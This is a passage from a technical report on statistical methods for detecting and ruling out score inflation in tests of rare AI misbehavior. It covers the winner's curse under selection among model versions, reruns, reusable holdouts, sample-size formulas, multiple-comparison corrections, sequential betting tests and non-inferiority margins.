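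Hu and Tang measured this gap in loops where language models rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better. The loops reused one selection set throughout, and Hu and Tang compared the selection score with accuracy on 600 held-out items. After 11 to 20 rounds, the selection score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13.6 points with 16 selection items, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256. Automated research increases the number of candidates. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) warn in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that their best score is the maximum of roughly 150 scores.

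The most doubtful assumption in the example is that versions fail independently. Versions of one model share most of their training, so they tend to fail on the same items, which makes their scores differ less and narrows the gap. Suppose every version fails on the same 0.5% of the items in the pool, and each also fails on another 0.5% independently. The lowest of 20 failure counts then averages 2.7, and the gap shrinks from 0.72 to 0.46 points. With 0.8% shared and 0.2% separate, the gap is 0.20 points. If all versions fail on the same items, they get the same score and picking the lowest creates no gap.

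Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, found that pairs drawn from 66 image classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. For rare misbehavior, overall agreement is a poor measure of how similar two versions are, because two versions that each fail 1% of items independently would still agree on 98% of them. Developers would learn more from the share of failures that the versions have in common.

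### When some versions really are better

Real candidates differ, so a low count is some evidence of a low true rate. How much depends on how the spread of true rates compares with the noise:

expected true rate = average + h × (observed rate − average), with h = s²/(s² + e²)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the versions' true rates and *e* is the standard error of one observed rate. If the true rates average 1% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and each test has 500 items, *h* is about 0.56. A version with one failure has an observed rate of 0.2% and an expected true rate of 0.55%, so on average a little over half of its apparent advantage is real.

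In Hu and Tang's experiments, the real part of the winner's advantage was often much smaller. With 16 selection items, the winner's advantage over its rivals on held-out items was between 1% and 51% of its advantage on the selection items.

The scores of rejected versions are therefore worth keeping, because the average over all candidates was not chosen for being low and so is not affected by the winner's curse. Suppose 20 versions had an average failure rate of 1% on the original test. If the winner fails 1% of equally hard fresh items, selection can explain the whole gap. If it fails 3%, and there are enough fresh items to rule out a true rate of 1%, selection among those versions cannot explain the whole gap. A more likely cause would be training on the test items, or fixes that covered only the failures developers had read.

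### Luck in the runs and fit to the items

A version can get a low count by chance in two ways. It may behave well on items where it sometimes misbehaves, or the test may contain few of the items that make it misbehave. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently each time, and the second data noise, which comes from which questions happen to be drawn. The total variance is the sum of the two variances.

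Rerunning the chosen version on the original items tells them apart. New runs bring new luck, so the part of the low score that came from lucky runs disappears on average. The items are the same, so any fit to them remains. The 20-version example can go three ways, depending on how failures arise:

| How each version fails | Selected score | Rerun on original items | Fresh items |
|---|---|---|---|
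| 1% chance on every item | 0.28% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| Half the time on 2% of items | 0.28% | 0.64% | 1.00% |
| Every time on 1% of items | 0.28% | 0.28% | 1.00% |

The middle row is calculated from the results of a single run. An item that failed must be vulnerable, so it has a 50% chance of failing again. An item that passed has about a 1% chance of being vulnerable, and so about a 0.5% chance of failing on the next run. With 1.39 failures and 498.61 passes in the first run, the expected number of failures in the rerun is 0.70 + 2.52 = 3.2, or 0.64% of the items.

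Wang's measurements suggest that lucky runs can matter a great deal. Prediction noise exceeded data noise in most comparisons between models. For two training runs from the same checkpoint, tested on SWE-bench Verified, the standard error due to data noise was about a sixth of that due to prediction noise, so the variance was about 1/36 as large. If misbehavior followed the same pattern, a rerun would remove about 97% of the winner's curse. It may well not, because Wang studied capability tests with many failures, and a rare misbehavior may depend much more on one particular kind of item.

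One rerun is noisy. In the top row it would produce 5 failures, give or take 2.2, which is hard to distinguish from the 3.2 in the middle row. Ten passes over the 500 items would produce about 50, 32 and 14 failures in the three cases. The developer should fix the number of passes beforehand and report the result for the version already chosen. Rerunning every version and choosing again would reintroduce the winner's curse.

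The rerun rate then replaces the selected score as the baseline for planning a fresh test. In the top row, no gap remains, so a fresh test planned around the original 0.72 points would be sized for a gap that came only from lucky runs. The middle row leaves 0.36 points, which takes more fresh items to detect than 0.72 would. The bottom row leaves the full 0.72, but rerunning the items can't show whether the fit to those 500 items came from selection, direct training or narrow fixes, because any of them can keep the rate low however often the developer reruns the same items.

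### What theory guarantees about a reused test

Choosing repeatedly based on earlier scores can create a larger gap than choosing once among fixed candidates. Mania and colleagues explain that when *k* models are fixed in advance, the largest error on *n* items is of order √(log(k)/n). If each model can depend on earlier scores, the error can reach √(k/n), which grows much faster with *k*.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) used random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* to show that reusing a holdout set can inflate scores. They generated 10,000 attributes unrelated to the labels, kept those whose correlation with the labels agreed on the training and holdout sets, and built a classifier from 500 of them. No classifier could beat 50% accuracy on new data, but this one scored over 63% on the reused holdout set.

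Their remedy, the reusable holdout, puts an algorithm called Thresholdout between the developer and the test. Applied to failure rates, it works like this:

1. The developer has a working set to use freely and submits a version for checking. The algorithm computes its failure rate on the working set and on the hidden holdout.
2. If the two rates differ by less than a threshold, blurred with random noise, the algorithm returns the working-set rate. The developer learns only that the two roughly agree.
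3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout rate plus noise and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Each answer reveals little about the holdout, so the developer cannot easily tune to it. With high probability, every answer stays within a chosen tolerance of the true value until the budget runs out. The number of checks can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of them reveal overfitting.

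*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives a simpler method for protecting a competition leaderboard. The method reports a new score only if that score beats the previous best by a set step, and rounds it to a multiple of that step. Otherwise it repeats the previous best, so a competitor cannot learn from tiny fluctuations. After *k* submissions scored on *n* test items, the error in the best score is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), whatever strategy the competitor uses.

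At misbehavior rates near 1%, neither guarantee is useful in practice. For 20 versions, 500 items and 95% confidence, even Hoeffding's inequality, the standard bound for versions fixed in advance, guarantees only that each observed rate is within 8.2 percentage points of the true rate. The Ladder's error bound is 26 points before multiplying by its unstated constant. Under the constants in Dwork and colleagues' theorem, guaranteeing accuracy to within half a point for 20 checks with a budget of one requires about 450 million holdout items. They do not intend those settings for direct use, and their experiment used 10,000 items with a threshold of 4 points. With that threshold, failure rates of 0.3% and 3% would count as agreeing.

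The bounds are loose partly because they don't account for how little a rare outcome varies. Hoeffding's inequality allows for a variance of up to 0.25, the value at a 50% failure rate, but at a 1% rate the variance is 0.0099. Measuring 20 fixed versions to within half a percentage point takes about 134,000 items under Hoeffding's inequality, but about 3,600 if the calculation uses the actual variance. Thresholdout has a similar problem. *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Feldman and Steinke, 2017) points out that this kind of noise is scaled to the range of possible outcomes, which for pass or fail is always 0 to 1, and scales it to the standard deviation instead. For 20 checks at a 1% rate, the paper's guarantee on the expected error is about 10 percentage points with 500 items and 0.6 with 50,000, which is a big improvement but still requires a very large test.

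The bounds also protect against an analyst who is trying to fool the test. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2019) found that such worst-case bounds are often no better than giving each analysis its own separate portion of the data. Here, each version would get 25 items, which would contain an average of 0.25 failures.

The Ladder's step size is also hard to choose when failures are rare. Suppose the leading version has 5 failures in 500 items and the step is half a percentage point. A later version must then have at most 2 failures to take the lead, and in 92% of repetitions at least one of 19 equally good rivals does. A step of a full percentage point would prevent this, but it would also keep a version that never misbehaves from taking the lead. Blum and Hardt's other variant sets its step by a significance test, but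 they caution that the approximation behind it needs failure rates that are not too close to zero. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues, 2016) showed that a determined competitor can still severely overfit a Ladder leaderboard when the sample is small.

Reusing a test set has often done less harm than the theory allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared public and final rankings in over 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. But *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) describes earlier work in which performance frequently fell between validation and test, especially on datasets of around 1,000 observations or fewer. A test with five expected failures is more like those small datasets than like the Kaggle competitions.

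### Does selection alone count as inflation?

Xu and colleagues treat the winner's curse as sampling luck, distinct from vendors tuning models to public benchmarks, and note that it persists on private tests. Keeping a test secret can stop developers from training on it, but it does not prevent the winner's curse if they still use its scores to choose a version. The word "inflation" can also sound like an accusation, which seems unfair to a team that only picked its best result.

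Hu and Tang define inflation more broadly, as the selection score minus held-out accuracy, which includes the effect of luck. Dwork and colleagues likewise describe testing many predictors and reporting only the best as a well-known cause of overfitting to a holdout set. Someone relying on the released model has good reason to prefer this broader definition, because a reported rate of 0.28% understates a true rate of 1% by the same amount whatever the cause. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction between which candidate happened to look best and how well the whole procedure of tuning and choosing will perform on new data.

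A sensible way to distinguish inflation from chance in one set of runs is to rerun the same version on the same items. If the low rate disappears, it was chance, and the developer can correct the report without writing new items. If the low rate persists in the rerun but not on an equally hard fresh test, and the difference is too large to be chance in the fresh sample, the original items no longer represent items of their kind for this version. This should count as inflation even if selection was the only cause, because the developers' use of the test produced it and rerunning the test will not reveal it.

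## How many fresh items does it take to detect inflation?

If a model misbehaves on 0.5% of original items and 1% of fresh ones, detecting the difference takes about 4,700 items in each set. This assumes 80% power, a two-sided false-positive rate of 5%, and unrelated sets of items. Matching fresh items to original ones can change the number needed.

### The sample-size formula

Call the true rate on original items *p₁* and the true rate on fresh items *p₂*, and suppose each test has *n* items with one run each. The standard error of the observed gap is

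SE = √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n}

A planned comparison has to meet two requirements:

1. False positives must be rare, so the developer declares a difference only if the observed gap exceeds a cutoff of 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap is zero, chance produces a gap beyond the cutoff, in one direction or the other, 5% of the time.
2. Detection must be likely. The observed gap varies around the true gap, and it exceeds the cutoff 80% of the time if the true gap lies 0.84 standard errors above the cutoff.

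The true gap must therefore be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting p₂ − p₁ equal to 2.80 × SE and solving for *n* gives

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

α is the false-positive rate, β is the chance of missing a real gap, and the *z* values are the matching points on the bell curve, 1.96 and 0.84. The bracketed term measures how much single results vary. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives a more general version that also covers two models answering the same questions.

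For rates of 0.5% and 1%, the squared sum is 7.85, the bracket is 0.014875 and the squared gap is 0.000025, which gives 4,670 items in each test, or 9,340 in all.

Developers can change the two error rates. Because inflation shifts scores in one direction, a one-sided test is defensible and lowers the requirement to about 3,680 items per test. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a framework for studies of whether AI helps people cause harm, recommends at least 95% power because missing a dangerous effect is worse than a false alarm. With a two-sided test, 95% power raises the requirement to about 7,730.

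In Miller's worked example, detecting a gap of 3 percentage points between two models' scores takes 969 questions, so he suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. For a model that fails 0.5% of original items, a 3-point gap would be a sevenfold increase in the failure rate, to 3.5%. With 1,000 items in each test, the smallest increase a developer could detect with 80% power is from 0.5% to about 1.85%.

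### Counting failures instead of items

When both rates are small, 1 − p is close to 1 and the bracket is nearly p₁ + p₂. Multiplying *n* by p₁ + p₂ gives the expected number of failures in the two tests together. With *R* for the ratio p₂/p₁, the base rate cancels:

total failures ≈ 7.85 × [(R + 1)/(R − 1)]²

A doubling needs about 70 failures across both tests and a tripling about 31, however rare the behavior is. An increase by half needs almost 200. The base rate determines only how many items a developer must run to collect those failures:

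| True rate on original items | Fresh rate is 2 times as high | 3 times | 5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 23,510 | 7,830 | 2,930 |
| 0.5% | 4,670 | 1,550 | 576 |
| 1% | 2,320 | 766 | 282 |
| 5% | 432 | 138 | 47 |
| Expected failures, both tests | 65 to 71 | 28 to 31 | 14 to 18 |

The rows above the last give the items needed in each test, for 80% power at a two-sided 5% level.

The formula relies on the bell curve, which describes small counts badly. In the fivefold column, the original test yields only two or three failures on average. With 47 items per test and true rates of 5% and 25%, Fisher's exact test has 71% power instead of the target 80%. For a tripling from 0.1%, where the original test yields about eight failures, its power is about 77%. A standard correction for Fisher's test adds roughly 2/(p₂ − p₁) items to each test, or about 400 extra items per test in the main example.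 If either test is likely to produce fewer than ten failures, the developer should calculate the power exactly or simulate it.

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, give a recipe for simulation. Applied to two misbehavior rates, it has three steps:

1. Assume a true rate for each test and draw a random number of failures for each from the binomial distribution.
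2. Apply the significance test planned for the real data.
3. Repeat this thousands of times. The power is the share of repetitions with a significant gap in the right direction.

The result depends on the assumed rates, so Card and colleagues recommend repeating the simulation over a range of them. They also accept assumptions based on development data, provided those results are not inflated. A developer who suspects inflation cannot rely on those results, and would do better to take the original rate from a rerun of the chosen version and try several ratios.

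### The original test limits the power

The table assumes that both tests can be as large as necessary. In practice the original test already exists, and nobody can enlarge it afterwards, because new items that played no part in development are fresh items. With *n₁* original items and *n₂* fresh ones, the squared standard error of the gap is

SE² = p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂

Adding fresh items shrinks only the second term. With 500 original items and a true rate of 0.5%, the first term alone gives a standard error of 0.32 percentage points, which is large compared with a gap of 0.5 points.

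Suppose the fresh test is unlimited, so the developer knows the fresh rate is exactly 1%. The developer then only has to check whether the original test produced surprisingly few failures for that rate. At a 1% rate, 500 items would produce five failures on average. The probability of no failures is 0.7%, of at most one is 4.0%, and of at most two is 12.3%. Under a one-sided 5% cap, only zero or one failure would therefore count as evidence of inflation.

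If the true rate on original items is 0.5%, the chance of no failures is 8.2% and the chance of exactly one is 20.5%. The power of the one-sided test is the sum, about 29%. A two-sided test would require zero failures, so its power would be 8%. The bell-curve formula overstates the one-sided power at 48%, so counts this small need an exact calculation.

| Fresh items, with 500 original items | Power to detect 0.5% against 1% (one-sided 5%) |
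|---|---|
| 500 | 12% |
| 5,000 | 19% |
| Unlimited | 29% |

With 500 original items and a true failure rate of 0.5% on them, even an unlimited number of fresh items gives 80% power only if the true failure rate on fresh items is about 1.8% or higher. A developer should therefore calculate the smallest increase an unlimited fresh test could detect before paying for thousands of fresh items.

Treating the original score as an exact number seems to avoid the limit. If 0.5% is a fixed benchmark with no uncertainty, only the fresh test contributes noise, and the number of fresh items is

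n₂ = [z_α/2 √(p₁(1 − p₁)) + z_β √(p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

The first square root describes the spread of results if the fresh rate is still 0.5%, and that spread sets the cutoff. The second describes the spread if the fresh rate is 1%. The answer is about 2,000 fresh items.

This calculation tests only whether the rate on new items is higher than the published number. A customer may want to know that, but the published number can be too low by chance. Suppose a model's true rate is 1% on both original and fresh items, but it fails only 2 of 500 original ones. A count that low or lower occurs 12% of the time. If the developer then runs 2,000 fresh items and compares the result with a fixed 0.4%, the fresh test will produce around 20 failures where 0.4% predicts 8. The difference will be significant about nine times in ten, even though there is no inflation. To attribute a gap to the use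 of the original test, the developer has to account for that test's own uncertainty.

### What existing benchmarks could detect

Kaur simulated the power of existing safety benchmarks to detect a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Kaur compared two models, but the same arithmetic applies to one model on two independent tests of equal size.

| Benchmark | Items | Power |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
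| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% |

None of the eight benchmarks Kaur examined reaches 80% power. The power figures reflect only the benchmarks' sizes and an assumed harm rate, since XSTest measures needless refusals and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The figures are also somewhat optimistic for a cautious developer, because Fisher's exact test has only about 12% power with 500 items on each side. When Kaur assumed a harm rate of 8% instead of 1%, half the benchmarks had adequate power.

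Kaur separates detecting inflation from certifying a low failure rate. Zero failures on all 520 AdvBench prompts is good evidence against a 1% failure rate, but 520 prompts would usually be too few to distinguish 1% from 0.5%. Ruling out inflation requires a margin and a separate calculation, so failing to detect it is not enough.

The problem is older than current safety tests. In 2020, Card and colleagues examined GLUE, then a popular collection of language tests, and estimated the smallest improvement over the best existing model that each test could detect with 80% power. SST-2, which tests whether models can recognize positive and negative opinions, had 1,821 test examples, and the best model already scored 97.2%. An improvement had to be about 1.02 percentage points to be detected with that power, but published improvements averaged 0.57. The researchers predicted that only 46% of the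 published comparisons they studied had adequate power, and they suggested enlarging or retiring the tests that had become too small. Fixing misbehavior creates the same problem, because each successful round of fixes leaves fewer failures with which to check the next.

### Why significant gaps are exaggerated

Low power also exaggerates the gaps that a developer detects, because only unusually large observed gaps reach significance. Suppose two tests of 500 items each have true failure rates of 0.5% and 1%. The smallest significant gap under a one-sided Fisher test is five failures to none, or 1 percentage point, which is twice the true gap. The average observed gap across all significant results in the expected direction is about 1.4 points, or 2.8 times the true gap.

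Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this factor the exaggeration ratio. For estimates that follow a bell curve, it is only 1.12 at 80% power, and they find that it becomes a problem below 50%. Jaksic, Perneger and Combescure (2026), in *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses*, simulated comparisons of two averages and measured a closely related bias. Significant estimates were on average 1.13 times the true difference at 80% power, 1.41 times at 50%, 1.78 times at 30% and 2.12 times at 20%. At any given power, one-sided tests exaggerated more than two-sided ones, because their lower cutoff lets them reach the same power with a smaller sample, which makes the estimates noisier.

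Gelman and Carlin recommend checking for exaggeration even after a study has finished, using an effect size from outside the data. Their main example is a study of 2,972 people in which very attractive parents had daughters 56% of the time and other parents 48%. Earlier research on sex ratios made a true difference of more than 1 percentage point implausible. If the true difference were 1 point, a statistically significant result from a study of this size would overstate it eightfold on average and would have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

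Researchers still disagree about how useful such a check is. *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool* (2025), a post on Daniël Lakens's blog, quotes Gelman as saying he thinks of these calculations mainly as having rhetorical value, and points out that the 2014 article recommended them more forcefully. In practice, a credible outside estimate is hard to find. For score inflation, developers could use the gap that selection alone would create among the versions tested, but they will rarely have a good estimate of how much training on the items added.

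A simpler remedy is to use a second batch of fresh items. The developer uses the first batch to decide whether a gap exists and the second to estimate the fresh rate, so selecting for a significant gap doesn't bias that estimate. If the original test is small, its rate may still be too low by chance, because a significant gap is more likely when the original test happened to record unusually few failures. Rerunning the original items removes the part of this error that came from chance variation between runs.

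The same bias affects planning. A developer who sees a fourfold increase in a pilot of 200 items and plans the full test to detect an increase of that size will probably make the test too small. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends planning for the smallest effect that would matter for safety. Gelman and Carlin warn that even this effect can be larger than the likely true one, which would leave the study underpowered. That matters less here, because a developer can accept missing inflation too small to change any decision, as long as nobody later treats the miss as proof that there was no inflation.

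### Testing many behaviors

Developers usually test for several kinds of misbehavior, such as deception, sabotage and cheating on tasks. If a developer runs ten independent tests for inflation at the 5% level, one for each behavior, and none of the scores is inflated, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of ten behaviors must reach a p-value of 0.005. Lazzeroni and Ray (2010), in *The cost of large numbers of hypothesis tests on power*, worked out what this costs in data. Without more data, a comparison that had 80% power on its own has about 50% as one of ten. Restoring the power takes more items for every behavior:

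| Behaviors tested | Items needed, relative to one behavior | Items per test for 0.5% against 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 4,670 |
| 5 | 1.49 | 6,950 |
| 10 | 1.69 | 7,900 |
| 50 | 2.16 | 10,100 |

Most of the increase comes from the first few tests. Using separate items for each behavior adds more to the total, so ten behaviors take about 79,000 fresh items.

Holm's method gives the same protection against any false alarm and detects at least as much. It orders the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/10, the second with 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method uses a looser standard, limiting the expected share of false alarms among the behaviors declared inflated. It finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th smallest p-value is at most *k* × 0.05/10, then declares the behaviors with the *k* smallest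 p-values inflated.

Suppose the six smallest of ten p-values are 0.002, 0.0054, 0.009, 0.014, 0.024 and 0.041, and the rest are above 0.1. One behavior counts as inflated under Bonferroni, two under Holm, five under Benjamini-Hochberg and six with no correction. Holm stops at two because 0.0054 is below 0.05/9 but 0.009 is above 0.05/8.

Benjamini-Hochberg makes sense for deciding which behaviors deserve a larger fresh test, because a false alarm leads only to some extra testing. If five of ten behaviors have inflated scores and the method finds them, its cutoff is around 0.025, and each behavior needs about 20% more items instead of 69% more. Holm suits a public statement that a particular score is inflated. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* argues for lenient corrections, since strict ones can hide real risks, and recommends reporting both corrected and uncorrected p-values. For clinical trials,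 *Methods to adjust for multiple comparisons* recommends planning the sample with Bonferroni even when the analysis will use a more powerful method, because the more powerful methods' cutoffs depend on data that haven't been collected yet.

The correction has to cover every comparison the developer made, including any left unreported. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalyzed nine models' published scores on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions. After a Holm correction for all 36 pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between models adjacent in the ranking were no longer significant.

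When failures are rare, five fresh failures and no original ones are enough for significance at a one-sided 5% threshold, but a 0.5% threshold requires eight. With 500 items per test, this raises the smallest significant gap from 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points. A stricter correction also makes significant gaps overstate the true gap by more, as *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI* found for brain-imaging studies.

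Pooling the behaviors avoids the correction because it makes only one comparison, between the model's overall rates of misbehavior on original and fresh items. Suppose ten behaviors each have 500 original and 500 fresh items, and every rate rises from 0.5% on the original items to 1% on the fresh ones. Each separate comparison has about 12% power, but the pooled one, with 5,000 items on each side, has about 87%. If only one behavior is inflated, the pooled rate rises from 0.5% to just 0.55%, and the power is below 10%. Pooling is therefore best for inflation that affects many behaviors a little, such as inflation from choosing a version by its average score. Each behavior must make up the same share of both tests, or a difference in the mix of items could be mistaken for inflation.

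### Looking at results as they arrive

Running thousands of agent scenarios takes time and money, so developers want to stop early if the answer becomes clear. But repeatedly checking an ordinary p-value raises the risk of a false alarm, because each check is another chance for random variation to produce a significant result. With five evenly spaced checks of normally distributed data, each at the 5% level, the risk is about 14%, and with ten checks it is about 19%.

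One solution is to schedule a few looks at the data in advance and use stricter cutoffs for the early ones. The O'Brien-Fleming rule, common in medical trials, requires very strong evidence to stop at the first look, and its final cutoff is close to the usual one. With five looks, it raises the maximum test size by only about 3%, from 4,670 items to about 4,800, and often lets the developer stop sooner.

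Other methods allow a look after every result. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes them as a form of betting against the hypothesis under test, which here is that the two true rates are equal. For rare failures, the bet can be very simple. The developer runs the original items again, in random order, and runs one fresh item alongside each. If the true rates are equal, each failure is equally likely to come from either test. The developer starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets that the fresh rate is twice the original one:

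- After a fresh failure, multiply the wealth by 4/3.
- After an original failure, multiply it by 2/3.
- If neither item fails, leave it alone.

If there is no inflation, the average multiplier is 1, so the bets make no profit on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore check the wealth after every item, declare inflation if it reaches 20, and keep the false-positive rate at or below 5%. A wealth process with this guarantee is called an e-process. *CELEUS* (2026) uses one to evaluate language models with fewer labeled samples. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) gives two models the same stream of prompts and trains a small neural network to place the bets. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) applies the idea to audits in which the auditor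 chooses each new test case based on earlier results.

The betting rule alone has no criterion for stopping when there is no inflation. Abraham Wald's sequential test, developed in the 1940s, adds a lower limit. For 80% power and a one-sided 5% false-positive rate, the test stops with a finding of inflation when the wealth reaches 16 and without one when the wealth falls to about 0.21. By Wald's approximation, this takes an average of 34 failures if the rate has doubled and 23 if it has not changed. With an original rate of 0.5%, both cases require an average of roughly 2,250 items per test, nearly 40% fewer than the 3,680 needed for the one-sided test of fixed size. However, an unlucky sequence can require more items than the fixed-size test.

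A confidence sequence is the corresponding tool for estimates: a series of intervals, one after each result, that all contain the true rate at once with 95% probability. The choice of formula matters greatly when failures are rare. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses an interval that extends on either side of the observed rate by

√{ln[2 log₂(2n)/δ] / (2n)}

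where δ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. After 4,670 items, this is 2.6 percentage points. The same kind of bound for a single look would give 2.0 points, so continuous looking widens the interval by 30%, which would take 70% more items to undo. But both are far too wide for a rate of 1%, where the textbook formula gives about 0.3 points. Like the bounds for reused tests, the formula builds on Hoeffding's inequality, and narrowing the interval to 0.25 points would take more than half a million items. Confidence sequences built from bets or from the observed variance are much narrower at low rates.

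A small original test limits sequential methods too. With 500 original items and failure rates of 0.5% and 1%, the paired comparison produces seven or eight failures on average before the original items run out. The wealth cannot reach 20 with fewer than eleven failures, even if all of them come from fresh items.

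## How many fresh items does it take to rule out meaningful inflation?

If a model's true misbehavior rate is 0.5% on both tests, ruling out inflation of half a percentage point takes about 2,500 items in each test, and ruling out a doubling of the rate takes about 5,100. Both figures assume 80% power, a 5% chance of wrongly ruling out inflation that large, and equally hard sets of unrelated items.

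Finding no significant gap is much easier than ruling out a meaningful one, but it proves much less, because two tests of 500 items each usually miss a rise in the failure rate from 0.5% to 1%. Even if a model fails 2 of 500 original items and 2 of 500 fresh ones, Newcombe's 95% interval for the true gap runs from −1.09 to +1.09 percentage points.

### Power computed after the fact

Some researchers try to strengthen a nonsignificant result by computing its power afterwards. Suppose a model fails 3 of 500 original items and 5 of 500 fresh ones. The gap of 0.4 percentage points has a one-sided p-value of 0.24. To compute what is called observed power, the researcher assumes that the true gap is also 0.4 points and calculates how often such a comparison would detect it, which is about 17% of the time.

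Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, showed that this number adds nothing. Let *z* be the observed gap divided by its standard error, and *Z* a random draw from the standard bell curve. Then

p-value = P(Z > z)

observed power = P(Z > 1.645 − z)

Observed power and the p-value both depend only on *z*, so observed power is the p-value on another scale. A result exactly at the 5% threshold always has an observed power of 50%, and a nonsignificant result always has less. Nobody can therefore use observed power to argue that the test had high power but the gap still did not appear.

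This reasoning can also lead to the wrong conclusion. With 8 fresh failures instead of 5, the p-value falls to 0.06 and observed power rises to 45%. A developer who treats higher power as support for "no inflation" would find the result with 8 failures more reassuring, even though its gap is two and a half times as large.

A variant finds the true gap that the comparison would probably have detected and treats it as an upper limit. Hoenig and Heisey give a counterexample with an estimate of 2 and a 95% interval from −0.01 to 4.01. The test has 97% power to detect a true value of 4, which seems to rule that value out, yet 4 lies inside the interval. Replication Index's *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (2016) agrees that observed power is usually uninformative for a single test, but defends other power calculations that use observed effect sizes. Power calculated before the test, for a gap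 chosen in advance, is still the right tool for planning.

### Reversing the burden of proof

An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption of no inflation and asks for evidence against it. To rule out inflation, a developer has to start from the opposite assumption:

- Null hypothesis: the true gap is at least *M*.
- Alternative: the true gap is smaller than *M*.

The margin *M* is the largest inflation that the developer would treat as unimportant. The developer rejects the null hypothesis if the upper end of the interval for the gap is below *M*. A two-sided 90% interval gives a 5% chance of wrongly ruling out a gap equal to *M*, because only the interval's upper end matters.

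Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test and use it to show that a new treatment is not worse than an existing one by more than a set amount. An equivalence test also requires the lower end of the interval to lie above −*M*. Inflation has only one direction, so the non-inferiority test suits it better.

With a margin of 0.5 points, detecting inflation and ruling out meaningful inflation can give any combination of answers:

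| 90% interval for the gap, in points | Inflation detected? | Inflation of 0.5 points ruled out? |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 to +0.3 | No | Yes |
| +0.1 to +0.4 | Yes | Yes |
| −0.3 to +0.9 | No | No |
| +0.1 to +0.9 | Yes | No |

The second row means that some inflation exists but is small. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, found this pattern with a margin of 10 points. Four models showed statistically detectable differences between their scores in the two languages, but the differences were at most 4.8 points, and all four passed the equivalence test.

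Small tests commonly produce the result in the third row. *Stateful CARS* (2026), a study of AI agents, set a margin of 0.10 on a reward score in advance but had only 15 tasks. Four of six variants failed the non-inferiority test because their intervals were too wide. The paper correctly treats these failures as a sign of too little data rather than evidence that the variants were worse.

Reversing the burden also means that anything that makes the two tests look alike helps the developer pass. A careless detection study tends to miss inflation too, but a miss there supports few claims. If the fresh items merely paraphrase the original ones, for example, much of the model's fit to the originals will carry over. Drug regulators have the same concern about assay sensitivity, a trial's ability to reveal a difference that exists. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority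 and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) says that doubtful assay sensitivity can make such a comparison uninterpretable, and that the most direct check is a third group given a placebo. An AI developer could similarly run an older version that is known to misbehave. If the fresh items do not provoke misbehavior in that version either, the released model's low rate on them shows little.

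### The calculation for a margin in percentage points

Let δ be the true gap. The upper end of the interval is the observed gap plus 1.645 standard errors. For it to fall below *M* in 80% of repetitions, *M* has to exceed δ by 1.645 + 0.84 = 2.49 standard errors. Solving for the number of items in each test gives

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (M − δ)²

If both rates are 0.5% and the margin is 0.5 percentage points, the squared sum is 6.18, the bracket is 0.00995 and the squared margin is 0.000025, which gives 2,460 items per test. Detecting a rise from 0.5% to 1% with a one-sided test takes 3,680 items per test, because results vary more at a rate of 1% than at 0.5%.

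*Tutorial in Biostatistics* (Julious and Campbell, 2012) recommends this formula for clinical trials, with the one-sided error rate of 2.5% that drug regulators usually choose. That stricter rate raises the requirement to about 3,120 items.

The calculation assumes that there is no inflation. If the true rates are 0.5% and 0.6%, the inflation is only 0.1 points, but ruling out the 0.5-point margin now takes 4,230 items. If they are 0.5% and 0.75%, it takes 12,300. The number of items needed grows without limit as the true gap approaches the margin, so a developer who expects a little inflation should include it in the calculation.

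A smaller margin also requires more items. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the margin, so halving the margin quadruples it. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) calculated how many items it takes to show that a compressed model scores about the same as its original. With typical disagreement between the two models on MMLU, a knowledge test, it takes 962 items for a margin of 3 points, 2,164 for 2 points and 8,656 for 1 point.

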